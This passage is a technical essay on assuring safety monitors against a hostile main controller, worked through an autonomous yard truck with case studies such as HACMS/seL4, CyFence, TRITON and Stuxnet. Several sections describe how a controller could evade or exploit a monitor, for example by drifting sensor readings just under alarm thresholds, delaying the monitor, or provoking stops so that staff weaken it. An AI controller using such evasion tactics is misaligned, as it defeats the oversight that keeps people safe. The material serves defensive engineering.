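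Engineers can build such uncertainty into the barrier condition by adding a term for disturbances, such as a slippery surface or a slope. The condition must then hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. Monitors that simulate trajectories can similarly compute all the paths the machine might take. Bounds protect against a hostile controller better than averages do, because an attacker can wait for the worst conditions but can't make a surface more slippery than the bound allows. The yard would still need to measure the bounds and stop using the truck when conditions go beyond them.

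Hobbs and colleagues state that a properly assured monitor guarantees safety with any main controller, but they also warn that this kind of protection is not a substitute for some level of confidence in that controller. The two statements are consistent if the guarantee is only as good as the model. A small error in the model may never matter with a well-behaved controller, which seldom takes the machine to the edge of the envelope, but a hostile controller can take it there every day. An assurance case that places no trust in the controller therefore needs wider margins and better measurements than one in which the monitor is only a second line of defence.

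### A test with a simulated attack

Among these recent experiments, only one included anything like an attack. In the experiment by Nesti and colleagues, a neural network drove a small rover along a corridor. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and in the inner zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. The monitor and the network ran on the same chip, with software to keep them apart.

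The network normally drove the rover at up to 1 m/s, and the simulated attacker doubled its speed command. The rover wove from side to side, and the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. The rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. In other tests, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds when somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and it prevented a collision when the network's command was fixed to drive the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s.

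These results support the basic design, but the attack was mild, and the researchers acknowledge that it might not count as a proper cyber-attack. The attacker multiplied the speed by a constant and did not try to find the moment or direction in which the monitor was weakest.

The safety argument also had a weakness. The researchers made the zones at the sides of the rover smaller than the one in front, to avoid constant stops in a corridor about two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. But that limit was inside the component that the monitor was supposed to guard against, and the simulated attack removed it. Although the rover did not crash, an assessor could not accept the side zones on that reasoning.

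The second test machine was a pendulum that a motor balances upright. The main controller was again a neural network, and the danger came from a person pushing the pendulum, not from an attacker or a fault in the network. The monitor switched to a simple backup controller when the pendulum left a region from which recovery was certain, and returned control to the network only when the pendulum was nearly upright again.

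The guarantee holds only if the monitor predicts the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. The researchers explain this but left the prediction out because they had little computing time, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is reasonable for a laboratory demonstration with a network that isn't hostile, but not for the truck, because an attacker would look for such a command.

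### Evidence for the monitor's design

The calculations become part of an assurance case only when someone shows that they fit the real machine. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) develops such an argument for an aircraft whose neural network sends its commands through a barrier filter. American military airworthiness rules assume that engineers can verify a controller directly, which is impractical for a complex network. The paper examines two sections of those rules and identifies two criteria for which an argument about the filter could replace some of that verification.

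Most of the work goes into showing that the barrier functions are correct. The table gives some of the claims that Rowanhill and colleagues list, applied to the truck.

| Claim | Evidence for the truck |
|---|---|
| The safety limit is correct | A written limit on the gap ahead, which reviewers and the yard's safety authority have approved |
| The model of the machine is good enough | Brake and acceleration tests with a full load, compared with the model |
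| The model of disturbances is good enough | Measured bounds for rain, slopes, worn tyres and hot brakes |
| The delays are known | Measurements from the start of a danger to the first braking force |
| The mathematics is correct | The derivation of the stopping distance, checked by someone who did not write it |
| The corner cases work | Tests at top speed with the controller commanding full power until the brakes take hold |

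The last test is cheap and unusually informative because the yard's staff can simulate the attack themselves. An engineer loads a program that only demands full power, points the truck at a foam block and measures the gap left when the truck stops. If the gap is smaller than the calculation predicts, at least one of the figures is wrong.

Rowanhill and colleagues say that their argument covers only hazards that somebody has written down as constraints for the filter, so even a perfect rule for the gap ahead doesn't protect a worker behind the cab. The argument also relies on a reduced set of verified properties of the main controller. If the controller may be hostile, that set has to be empty, and the yard can't use even the controller's documented top speed or command rate as evidence.

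## How is the monitor protected from the controller it watches?

The stopping-distance rule works only if the truck's monitor runs the right program, on time, with true readings from its scanner. A hostile controller that can change any of these can bypass the rule. The separation premise must therefore cover everything the monitor depends on, as well as the route from the monitor to the wheels.

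### The paths that must be closed

| What the controller must not reach | What it could otherwise do | What would prevent it on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's code | Replace the rule with one that never brakes | No connection through which the controller can load software |
| Its memory | Overwrite the measured gap with a larger one | Separate memory, or hardware that blocks access |
| Its timing | Keep a shared processor busy so that the check runs late | A processor of its own, or a guaranteed share of a common one |
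| Its sensors | Send false distances or switch the scanner off | A scanner wired only to the monitor |
| Its power | Turn the monitor off | A separate supply, and brakes that apply when the monitor loses power |
| Its settings | Change the assumed braking from 3 to 6 m/s² | Settings that change only when somebody turns a key |
| The actuators, by a route that avoids the monitor | Drive the motor against the brakes | A relay that disconnects the motor when the monitor brakes |

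Even a short delay in the monitor's response can cause a collision. At 6 m/s, the truck needs 8.6 m to stop if the monitor takes 0.25 s to act. If a hostile controller delays the monitor by another 0.1 s, the truck needs 9.7 m and would hit an object 8.6 m away at about 2.6 m/s.

The last row shows a gap in the truck's design: the monitor has its own brake line but no control over the motor. If the braking figure of 3 m/s² comes from tests with the motor idling, a controller that keeps commanding full power cancels 2 m/s² of it. The truck would then need almost 23 m to stop from 6 m/s. The monitor's brake signal should therefore also open a relay in the motor's supply within the same 0.25 s, which makes the relay part of the trusted base. The controller must also have no means of releasing the monitor's brakes.

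### Means of separation and what each must trust

Engineers have several ways to close these paths, and they often combine them.

| Means | How it works | What the case has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | The monitor has its own processor, memory, sensor and power supply | The wiring, and the absence of shared parts that nobody noticed |
| Separation kernel | A small operating system keeps programs apart and passes only permitted messages | The kernel, its configuration, the processor, and any device that can write to memory |
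| A processor's protected area | The chip reserves some memory and devices for trusted code | The chip, the code that starts first, and everything else in the protected area |
| One-way link | Data can leave the monitor, but no hardware exists to carry data back | The link itself, and the absence of a second connection |
| Physical key switch | The monitor accepts a new program only when somebody turns a key | Whatever reads the switch, and whoever holds the key |

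Separate hardware is the easiest option to justify in an assurance case because an inspector can trace the wires. The truck has room for it, but a small drone may not, and an existing vehicle may already run everything on one computer. Those machines need a separation kernel or a protected area.

One-way links and key switches give narrower protection. A one-way link could let the yard's dispatcher see the monitor's readings without opening a path back to it, and a key switch could protect the monitor's settings. Neither would keep a program that shared the monitor's processor out of the monitor's memory.

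### HACMS: attacking two aircraft before and after a redesign

The best-known test of a separation kernel comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Professional attackers, called the Red Team, tried to take over a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. They attacked both aircraft before and after a redesign.

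The Red Team's first attacks succeeded easily. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* reports that the team compromised the quadcopter in several ways, including by hijacking its unencrypted communications. The team compromised the Little Bird within an hour, although DARPA's *HACMS* says Boeing's engineers had been confident that it was immune. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

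Each aircraft had a flight computer that flew it and a mission computer that communicated with the ground and managed the camera. On the Little Bird, the mission software was a single block of 87,000 lines of code running on Linux. An attacker who got into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer.

The redesign used seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines. A program running on seL4 can use only the memory, devices and message channels for which it holds an explicit permission. Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing's engineers moved the existing software onto it in stages:

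1. They ran the whole mission system, including Linux, inside a virtual machine on seL4. This step adds no security by itself.
2. They split the system into several compartments with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as encryption and communication with the ground, as small programs that run directly on seL4. They used Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the engineers assumed that an attacker could take it over.
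4. They analysed the security of the whole arrangement.

In the quadcopter's mission computer, the layout itself provides protection. The encryption program is the only route to the driver that sends messages to the flight computer, and it forwards only commands it can authenticate. A hostile camera program can send the encryption program bad data but cannot bypass it.

The Little Bird's flight computer kept a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer isolated it from the outside world. This isolation is a reasonable defence against an outsider, but it does not protect against a supplier who plants malicious logic in the flight computer.

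### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 developers proved with a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, for every possible input. They also proved three properties about the programs that run on it:

- **Integrity.** A program cannot change any data that the access policy does not allow it to change.
- **Authority confinement.** A program can never gain more permissions than the policy gives it.
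- **Confidentiality.** A program cannot learn about another program without permission, except possibly through timing.

A monitor needs integrity and authority confinement to protect its code, memory and settings. The kernel's developers also calculated an upper limit on how long its operations take, which helps with timing. But the monitor would still need a schedule that reserves enough processor time for it, whatever the controller does.

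The proofs have assumptions, each of which is a possible defeater. The processor has to behave as its description says, and somebody has to configure the permissions correctly. Some devices can write directly to memory, so the designer needs a separate hardware unit to restrict them. Klein and colleagues also list gaps in the proofs as they stood when they wrote:

- The proof about the program that sets up the permissions at start-up covered a precise model of that program, not its actual code.
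- Automatic proofs about the code that carries messages between compartments covered only one kind of connection.
- The complete chain of proofs, down to the compiled program, applied only to the ARMv7 family of processors.
- The argument from the kernel's properties to the security of the whole aircraft was informal.

The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, which belongs to a different family. An assessor would therefore have to find out which processor the redesigned computer used before citing the full chain as evidence.

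The first complete proof of the kernel's code, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods. At that rate, nobody would try to verify 87,000 lines of mission software. But other projects can reuse the proof as long as they keep to its assumptions, so the HACMS engineers did not have to repeat it. Klein and colleagues say that Boeing engineers, not specialists in formal verification, did most of the redesign.

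### What the attackers could and could not do

After the redesign, the Red Team had the design documents, source code and compiled programs, so the defence did not depend on secrecy. According to DARPA, the team spent six weeks attacking the Little Bird and failed to break in. The programme then gave the attackers full control of the compartment that ran the camera, but they could not get out of it or disrupt anything beyond it.

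In February 2017, the team repeated the experiment in flight over Arizona, with somebody on board who could take over. (DARPA mentions two test pilots, while Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot.) Cofer and colleagues describe two attacks:

- Malicious camera software, imitating an attack through a supplier, tried to change the helicopter's route and take it into simulated forbidden airspace.
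- A compromised device in a maintenance socket tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera.

Neither attack achieved its aim. In its final report, the Red Team reported finding no failure of isolation in the formally verified components and called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack".

The people who built and funded the system wrote these accounts, and six weeks without a successful attack does not prove that no attack could succeed. The comparison is still persuasive, because the original helicopter was compromised within an hour, while the redesigned one withstood attack even when the attackers started inside it. DARPA's claim that the attackers were mathematically guaranteed to stay in their compartment goes further than the published proofs support, because Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the last step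 is informal.

HACMS also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Isolation can keep the truck's monitor intact, but the monitor still has to handle valid commands that are harmful.

### CyFence: a check on the controller's own processor

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts the monitor on the same chip as the controller, in a protected area that the controller's software cannot read or change. TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors, provides this area. The paper applies the design to an anti-lock braking system, which is designed to keep each wheel's slip (how much the tyre skids) close to the value at which the car brakes best.

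The protected code receives the sensor readings before the controller does. In each cycle, it checks that the controller's answer arrives on time and that the system stays within bounds. If either check fails, the protected code starts a recovery, in this case by switching to an unmodified second controller. The main controller stays outside the protected area because its complexity and frequent updates would make the protected code harder to verify.

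The bounds come from control theory. The slip of a healthy system settles towards its target, so the permitted range narrows with time t:

target ± e^(−ω·ξ·t)

Here ω describes how quickly the system responds, and ξ describes how strongly its oscillations are damped. The designer fixes both in advance and stores them in the protected area.

The researchers simulated a car braking from 35 to 5 m/s while an attacker changed the target slip from its correct value of 0.12.

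| Target slip | Braking distance without CyFence | Time to detect the attack | Braking distance with CyFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.87 m | – | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 63.63 m | 0.88 s | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 71.87 m | 0.29 s | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 90.68 m | 0.18 s | 63.87 m |

CyFence removed nearly all the effect of the two stronger attacks. But with it running, the moderate attack did more harm than the strongest one because it took longer to detect. An attacker would look for the setting that adds the most braking distance before detection, and the researchers measured braking distances for only three settings.

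They also tampered with the controller's internal parameters and its output. Detection took between 0.18 and 0.88 seconds across the 25 variants they list. At 6 m/s, the truck would travel more than 5 m in 0.88 seconds, so a check that waits for abnormal behaviour is too slow for the yard. The protected area could instead run the stopping-distance rule, which doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

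On a development board, the check and the switches in and out of the protected area added 27 microseconds of computing time with a precomputed table, or 502 without one. The braking system repeats its calculation every 5,000 microseconds, so even the slower version uses only about a tenth of the time available.

Longari and colleagues accept that their check misses tampering that stays within the bounds, but argue that this is harmless because the brakes still work properly there. Their other main assumption is that sensor data arriving over the vehicle's internal network can be trusted. This is harder to accept when the controller may be hostile, because an attacker on that network could feed the check false readings even if the check itself were perfectly protected. The truck's monitor avoids this problem because its scanner has its own wire.

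### TRITON: an attack on the safety system itself

TRITON, also called TRISIS, is malware designed to take over safety controllers. According to an FBI notice, attackers used it against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June 2017 and again in August. It targeted the plant's safety monitors, Schneider Electric Triconex controllers that shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

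Safety controllers are supposed to be isolated, but according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), plants often connect them to the same network as ordinary controllers, which saves wiring and lets operators see both on one screen. Engineers may also log in to this network from their office computers, so an attacker who takes over one of those computers can reach the safety controllers the same way. In the TRITON attack, the intruders were in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

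ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, states that the malware needed a network connection and also needed the controller's physical key switch to be in the "program" position. At the plant, the switch was in that position during normal operation. If the key had been in the "run" position, the attackers could not have loaded their own logic by this method.

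The attack was discovered because the plant shut down, which the attackers probably did not intend. A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on each output, so a random fault in one of them does no harm. If the processors fail altogether, the outputs can go to a safe state. During the attack, the three processors' copies of the program failed a consistency check, and the controllers shut the process down.

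The safe outcome should not reassure the yard much. Voting protects against one faulty processor, but if an attacker loads the same malicious program into all three without a mistake, they fail from a common cause and the vote is still unanimous.

According to an American analysis quoted in an alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017), disabling a safety controller does not by itself make a healthy process dangerous. An accident also requires a second attack, on the process itself. An assurance case about a hostile main controller already assumes that second attack. Dragos also considered physical damage less likely than a shutdown because causing damage requires detailed knowledge of the plant, but a supplier or insider may have that knowledge.

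Dragos compares several ways to connect a safety system to the rest of a plant. A read-only firewall lets operators see safety data while blocking attempts to reprogram the safety controllers. Engineers then have to walk to the safety workstation to make a change, but this is a minor inconvenience because safety programs change much less often than ordinary control programs. An attacker may still find a flaw in the firewall. A one-way link is safer because it removes the return path. A separate network is also safer than the firewall, but it prevents the ordinary controllers from using the safety sensors' data.

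Schneider Electric's advice, which the Canadian alert repeats, includes keeping the controllers in locked cabinets and never leaving them in program mode. Operators should see an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the program position. The computers that program the controllers should connect only to the safety network. For the truck, this means programming the monitor from a separate laptop that never connects to the main controller.

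### Attacks on safety logic in 2026

Recent attackers have targeted internet-accessible industrial controllers, which are easier to attack than a separate safety controller. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a warning from seven US agencies, updated in July, describes these attacks. At one site, the attackers loaded a program that kept the controller's normal functions but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss, but the agencies mention no injuries.

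Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens' product security team on *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). Unit 42 reports that the group behind these attacks moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls at water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. It relies on government reporting for the claim about safety controls, so this is not a second, independent finding. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) adds that the group extended its tools from one manufacturer's equipment to several between February 2025 and August 2026.

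In the case the FBI describes, the safety limits were part of the same program as the ordinary control logic, so anyone who could change one could change the other. The yard would create the same weakness if its monitor were a "stop for any object" rule in the main controller's software.

The agencies advise owners to check a controller's program and then put its physical mode switch in the run position. The check comes first because the switch locks in whatever program is already loaded. After each maintenance visit, the yard should have someone other than the technician compare the monitor's program and settings with the approved copy, then turn the key to run and take it away.

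## What harm remains possible when the monitor works?

Even when the truck's monitor is running the right program and the main controller cannot reach it, the monitor enforces only one rule, about the gap ahead, and relies on measurements to do so. A hostile controller can therefore do harm without breaking the rule. The table sorts that harm into four classes.

| Class | Example with the truck | Why the monitor doesn't prevent it |
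|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | The controller stops far more often than the work requires, and the brake pads wear out before the yearly inspection | Each stop is safe in itself |
| False measurements | An attacker makes a loading dock appear 2 m further away than it is | The rule is right, but its input is wrong |
| Provoked interventions | The controller drives at a parked trailer while a forklift follows close behind, and the monitor brakes | Braking is the correct response to the trailer |
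| Inaction | The trailer has pinned a worker against a wall, and the controller ignores an order to move off | Standing still is the truck's safe state |

### Stuxnet and slow damage

The best-known example of slow damage is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two very different versions of the attack. Both were designed to break the rotors of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium gas.

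The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the plant's protection system, which normally isolates faulty centrifuges and releases excess gas. The malware kept the exhaust valves shut so that the pressure rose, while it replayed 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop so that operators and alarm software received normal readings. The code tracked the pressure closely and could end the attack before a disaster. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted the rotors to fail early, not all at once, because mass destruction would have revealed the cause.

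The later version, from 2009, is closer to the truck's situation because it left this protection system working and attacked the separate system that sets the rotors' speed. In one run, it raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it took 50 minutes to slow the rotors almost to a standstill and bring them back up to speed. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain critical speeds and can break each time. If one broke, the protection system would isolate that centrifuge and keep the others running, as its designers intended.

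Langner found that only the earlier version of Stuxnet replayed recorded readings, although many accounts say the later version did too. The later version suspended the normal control program, so a display that took its data from the controller would have kept showing the last normal speed.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to 10% broke each year in normal operation, or about 870 a year at the plant's peak of 8,692. A loss of 1,000 in a few months stands out against that rate, but a slower attack might not have. Albright and colleagues add that Stuxnet switched off the motor drives' own warnings. They consider the malware a reasonable explanation for the losses but could not confirm that the plant used the types of drive it looked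 for.

Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program*, reports the more recent discovery of malware that falsified calculations rather than displays. Such an attack could mislead the engineers who design a machine as well as its operators.

### Limits on rates, totals and history

A cap on rotor speed would have blocked the run at 84,600 revolutions per minute but not the slowdown, because a centrifuge passes through the same speeds whenever it starts or stops. The danger came from the number of passes, which can't be determined from the rotor's current speed.

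The truck's brakes have the same weakness. Suppose a set of pads lasts for 100,000 stops, or one year at 400 stops a day for 250 days. The truck needs 3 seconds to reach 6 m/s and 2 seconds to stop again, so on a clear lane a hostile controller could make 720 stops an hour and wear out the pads in about 139 hours. Somebody would notice that, but if the controller made 800 stops a day instead of 400, the truck would only seem to drive a little jerkily, and the pads would wear out in six months. The monitor would still use a braking figure of 3 m/s², which the truck could no longer achieve.

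A limit on the rate, such as 60 stops an hour, slows the damage enough for people to find it. A limit on the total caps the damage at a chosen point. The monitor could count stops and, after 50,000, keep the brakes applied until a technician has inspected the pads. A limit based on history also accounts for timing. Ten stops in one minute heat the brakes more than ten stops in an hour, so the monitor could limit a running sum that rises with each stop and falls as the brakes cool.

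The monitor can count stops using its own measurement of speed. The count must survive a loss of power, and the controller must have no way to reset it. Counting stops would still miss a controller that applied power and brakes together, which wears the pads while the truck moves at a steady speed. A wear sensor wired to the monitor would detect pad wear from either cause.

Ordinary commands can damage much simpler equipment. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues tested attacks on a room-sized water treatment plant. They moved one attack to a simulation because it would have broken the pumps by rapidly switching them on and off.

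### Valid commands that can crash a drone

Some valid commands are harmful only in certain circumstances. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that the isolation in HACMS did not protect against such commands, such as one that opens a drone's parachute while the drone is still climbing.

The attacker controls the ground station and part of the drone's software, such as its network drivers, but not the flight controller. The attacker can send valid commands from the ground station and could use the network software to make them bypass a monitor on the drone. The defence therefore combines two earlier defences. The seL4 kernel separates the network software from the flight controller, and a monitor called DATUM checks each command's values, its place in the sequence and the conditions in which it is allowed.

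The team tested the monitor against three kinds of misuse:

- **A setting that is safe only in combination with others.** The flight software accepts a maximum pitch rate of up to 1,800 degrees per second, but earlier researchers had crashed a drone at 221 with certain other settings.
- **A command at the wrong moment.** The manual gives conditions for opening the parachute, but the flight software did not enforce them.
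- **A flight plan with the wrong number of waypoints.** In a reported incident that involved no attacker, a drone given a new plan began to follow parts of an old one.

The monitor detected all three. The table shows what the defence cost in a simulation with two widely used flight programs.

| | ArduPilot | PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message delay on ordinary Linux | 3.42 ms | 1.01 ms |
| Message delay with isolation | 3.81 ms | 6.69 ms |
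| Message delay with isolation and monitor | 4.06 ms | 6.94 ms |
| Memory on ordinary Linux | 38.5 MB | 89.7 MB |
| Memory with isolation and monitor | 85.3 MB | 135.1 MB |

The monitor itself added only 0.25 ms of delay. Most of the extra delay for PX4 came from how the isolated parts exchange data, which the researchers think they can improve.

The monitor detected all three attacks, but the team wrote the rules with those attacks in mind, which weakens the evidence. The drones' command language has more than 300 commands, and a rule protects only against a misuse that somebody has thought of. Amorim and colleagues also assume that the flight controller can be trusted. If it were compromised, it could open the parachute by itself.

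For the truck, such a rule has to act between the main controller and the machinery. The command to release the trailer is normal at a loading bay but dangerous at 6 m/s. The monitor could control a relay that lets the coupling open only when the monitor's own speed measurement is zero.

### Checks against physics and independent sensors

The truck's scanner has its own wire to the monitor, so the controller can't alter the readings. This separation would be too expensive on many machines. A cheaper truck might send its distance readings to the monitor over a network that the controller also uses.

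The monitor can check those readings against physics. In the general method Urbina and colleagues explain, a mathematical model predicts the next reading from earlier readings and commands, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual reading differs too much. For example, the water level in a tank should rise if an inlet valve is open. When the controller may be hostile, the prediction can't rely on the commands the controller reports, because it may have sent the machinery different ones.

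A physics check works only for objects the monitor already has a prediction for. If an attacker deletes a pedestrian from the scan entirely, the monitor has no prediction to check. It then needs a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control, preferably one that works on a different principle.

Checking a signal against a related one can limit the harm an attacker does undetected. Urbina and colleagues recorded data from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers and found many signals that rose and fell together. An attacker who controlled only one of two such signals could manipulate it less without being detected when the two were modeled together than when each was modeled separately.

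Another method is to add a small, secret variation to the commands and check whether it appears in the readings, as it should if the readings are genuine. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) warns that a variation large enough to be useful may disturb control of a safety-critical system too much. A hostile main controller would also know what to imitate if it added the variation itself.

No combination of sensor readings covers every attack. Bulusu notes that comparing sensors can miss an attack that changes how the machine behaves instead of what the sensors report. For example, an overloaded trailer lengthens the truck's stopping distance while every distance reading stays correct.

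### How far readings can drift without an alarm

An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay just below it. Suppose the cheaper truck approaches a loading dock at 6 m/s. The monitor uses its own sensor to detect when the truck passes a marker 30 m from the dock, so it starts with the correct distance. The truck reaches its braking point within 4 seconds, and in that time the attacker can falsify all 40 distance readings the monitor receives.

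For each reading, the monitor takes the previous one, subtracts the distance travelled according to its own speed measurement, and compares the result with the new reading. It raises an alarm if the difference is greater than a threshold τ. An attacker can add exactly τ to every reading without causing an alarm, so after n readings

error ≤ n·τ

With a threshold of 5 cm, the error can reach 40 × 5 cm = 2 m. The truck would then brake 2 m too late and could hit the dock at about 3.5 m/s.

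A lower threshold reduces the error but causes more false alarms, because honest readings also differ slightly from the prediction. The table assumes that these differences are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm.

| Threshold | Largest hidden error after 40 readings | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 2.0 m | 2 days |
| 4 cm | 1.6 m | 26 minutes |
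| 3 cm | 1.2 m | 37 seconds |

The monitor can do better by remembering small differences. It keeps a running total, adds the size of each new difference, subtracts a fixed allowance δ, and never lets the total fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total passes τ. An attacker who avoids the alarm is then limited to

error ≤ τ + n·δ

With a τ of 10 cm and an allowance of 1.5 cm, the error can't exceed 10 + 40 × 1.5 = 70 cm. False alarms are also much rarer than with the 5 cm threshold in the table.

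The yard can now add 70 cm to the stopping distance, so that the truck brakes 9.3 m from the dock instead of 8.6 m. The truck then stops in time even if the monitor never detects the attack. But the 70 cm limit depends on the marker, because the possible error grows with every reading. After ten minutes without a marker, the error could be about 90 m.

### Published results on limiting hidden attacks

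Urbina and colleagues propose judging a detector by how much damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time, compared with the average time between false alarms. They argue that the usual measure, the share of attacks caught, is useless against an attacker who adapts to the detector, because that share is then zero by definition.

In an experiment at a water plant, a team ran 20 undetected attacks, lasting 40 minutes on average. The attacker tried to make a tank overflow by reporting that the water was rising more slowly than it was. A detector that judged each reading separately let the tank overflow unless its threshold was so low that it raised false alarms constantly. A detector that kept a running total prevented a spill but raised one false alarm every 170 minutes. Operators who only have to look at a screen could accept that rate, but it would be too high if every alarm stopped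 the plant.

The second target was the water's acidity. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes. The attacker needed more than five minutes to reach that level undetected with the best of three models, and less than three minutes with the other two. None of the models could prevent the damage if the attacker had enough time, so the delay is useful only if a person or another safeguard acts in the extra minutes.

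These limits disappear if the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. The readings can then match the predictions perfectly while the machine goes wherever the attacker wants. A hostile controller already commands the actuators, so the monitor needs some measurements that the controller can't influence. In the dock example, these are the truck's speed and the marker.

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied how hidden errors affect a barrier filter that relies on an estimate of the machine's state. In their simulated example, the estimate could be wrong by at most 1.22 units in normal operation. An attacker who replaced all the sensor readings without triggering the alarm could raise that maximum to 19.37 units. The attack took the system into the unsafe region when the filter allowed only for the normal error,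 but the system stayed safe when the filter allowed for the larger one.

The larger margin can make a machine much less useful, since the machine has to stay further from every limit. Such a margin exists only if the machine settles by itself, as a hot tank cools to room temperature. Otherwise the hidden error can grow without bound. A truck's position doesn't settle at any particular value, so the dock example needs a marker.

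Stafström and colleagues also prove that if the threshold is high enough to rule out false alarms, their error limit under attack is at least as large as the normal one, and it is usually larger. A designer who wants to keep the normal margin therefore generally has to accept some false alarms. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, lowering the threshold by a quarter often added few false alarms. The proofs cover only linear systems with known limits on disturbances.

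### Provoked interventions

An attacker can also exploit a monitor that responds correctly. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, analysed the hazards of a research vehicle for the University of York's guidance. They found that an attacker could trigger the emergency brake at a chosen moment, such as in the middle of a road junction, by sending false data to the vehicle's planner. They also treat too-frequent emergency stops as a hazard in themselves. They recommend checking that the camera feed is live and the image good enough, which should prevent some accidental stops but not deliberate ones.

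In the yard, the hostile controller waits until a forklift is close behind the truck and then drives towards a parked trailer. The monitor brakes the truck to avoid the trailer. If the truck brakes at 3 m/s² from 6 m/s, it travels 6 m before it stops. A forklift at the same speed travels 15 m if its driver takes 1 second to react and it then brakes at 2 m/s². The forklift therefore hits the truck if it was less than 9 m behind.

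The gap ahead must allow for the truck's weakest braking, but the forklift's following distance must allow for the truck's strongest braking, so the yard has to measure both. If an empty truck on dry concrete can brake at 6 m/s², it stops in 3 m and the forklift needs a gap of 12 m. The controller could also brake just as hard through its own brake line, so the yard needs a rule about following distance even if nobody ever triggers the monitor.

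Provoking the monitor also helps the attacker because the stops look like a fault in the monitor. If a truck makes an emergency stop ten times a day, staff may begin to reset it without checking why it stopped, or ask a technician to make the monitor less sensitive. The attacker would then have weakened the monitor without having access to it. The yard can prevent this by taking a truck out of service after, say, two unexplained stops in a shift and having someone inspect the controller before anyone adjusts the monitor.

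The risk is greater if the monitor can do things that the controller can't. In a chemical plant, for example, an emergency system might vent gas that the normal controls can't release. Urbina and colleagues say that an automatic response has to be safe even when the alarm is false. If the controller is hostile, the response has to be safe whenever the controller can trigger it. This requirement also affects the choice of safe state.

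### Harm by doing nothing

The safety envelope forbids dangerous states, but some accidents happen because a machine fails to act. The earlier version of Stuxnet raised the pressure in centrifuges partly by keeping valves shut when they should have opened. A plant whose cooling pump stays off may be safe for several minutes and then overheat.

A monitor can deal with a controller's failure to act if the rule includes a deadline and the monitor can do more than block commands. For example, if the temperature passes 80 °C and coolant is not flowing within 10 seconds, the monitor starts a second pump. The monitor needs its own measurements of temperature and flow, and a pump that the controller can't switch off.

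Blocking a command can also cause harm. Amorim and colleagues note that a skilled operator might break the parachute rule to slow a drone and avoid a head-on crash. Their monitor would block that command. The designer could give the operator an override, but an attacker who controlled the ground station could use it too.

The truck's monitor can't free the worker pinned against the wall, because it can only brake. An automatic rule for moving the truck would depend on correctly identifying the safe direction, and a mistake could make the injury worse. A better solution is a hand control beside the cab that bypasses the main controller and moves the truck at walking pace for as long as somebody holds it. The hand control and its wiring would become part of the trusted base. The control should work only with a key, since anyone who can use it can also move the truck towards a person.

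## Which protections still work when all the connected software is suspect?

The truck's monitor is a small programmable computer. Its separate wiring protects it from a compromised main controller, but not from a supplier or technician who loads the wrong program. Many plants are more exposed because their safety monitors share a network with the controllers they watch. The designer of such a plant has to ask what would still prevent an accident if an attacker controlled every programmable device on the site.

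### Protections with no program to change

Many of the protections that still work are older than computers. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) lists safeguards that are common in chemical plants and that nobody can change over a network. They include pressure relief valves, mechanical overspeed trips, check valves and current-monitoring relays. The table adds safeguards for other machines.

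| Protection | How it works | What it prevents | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
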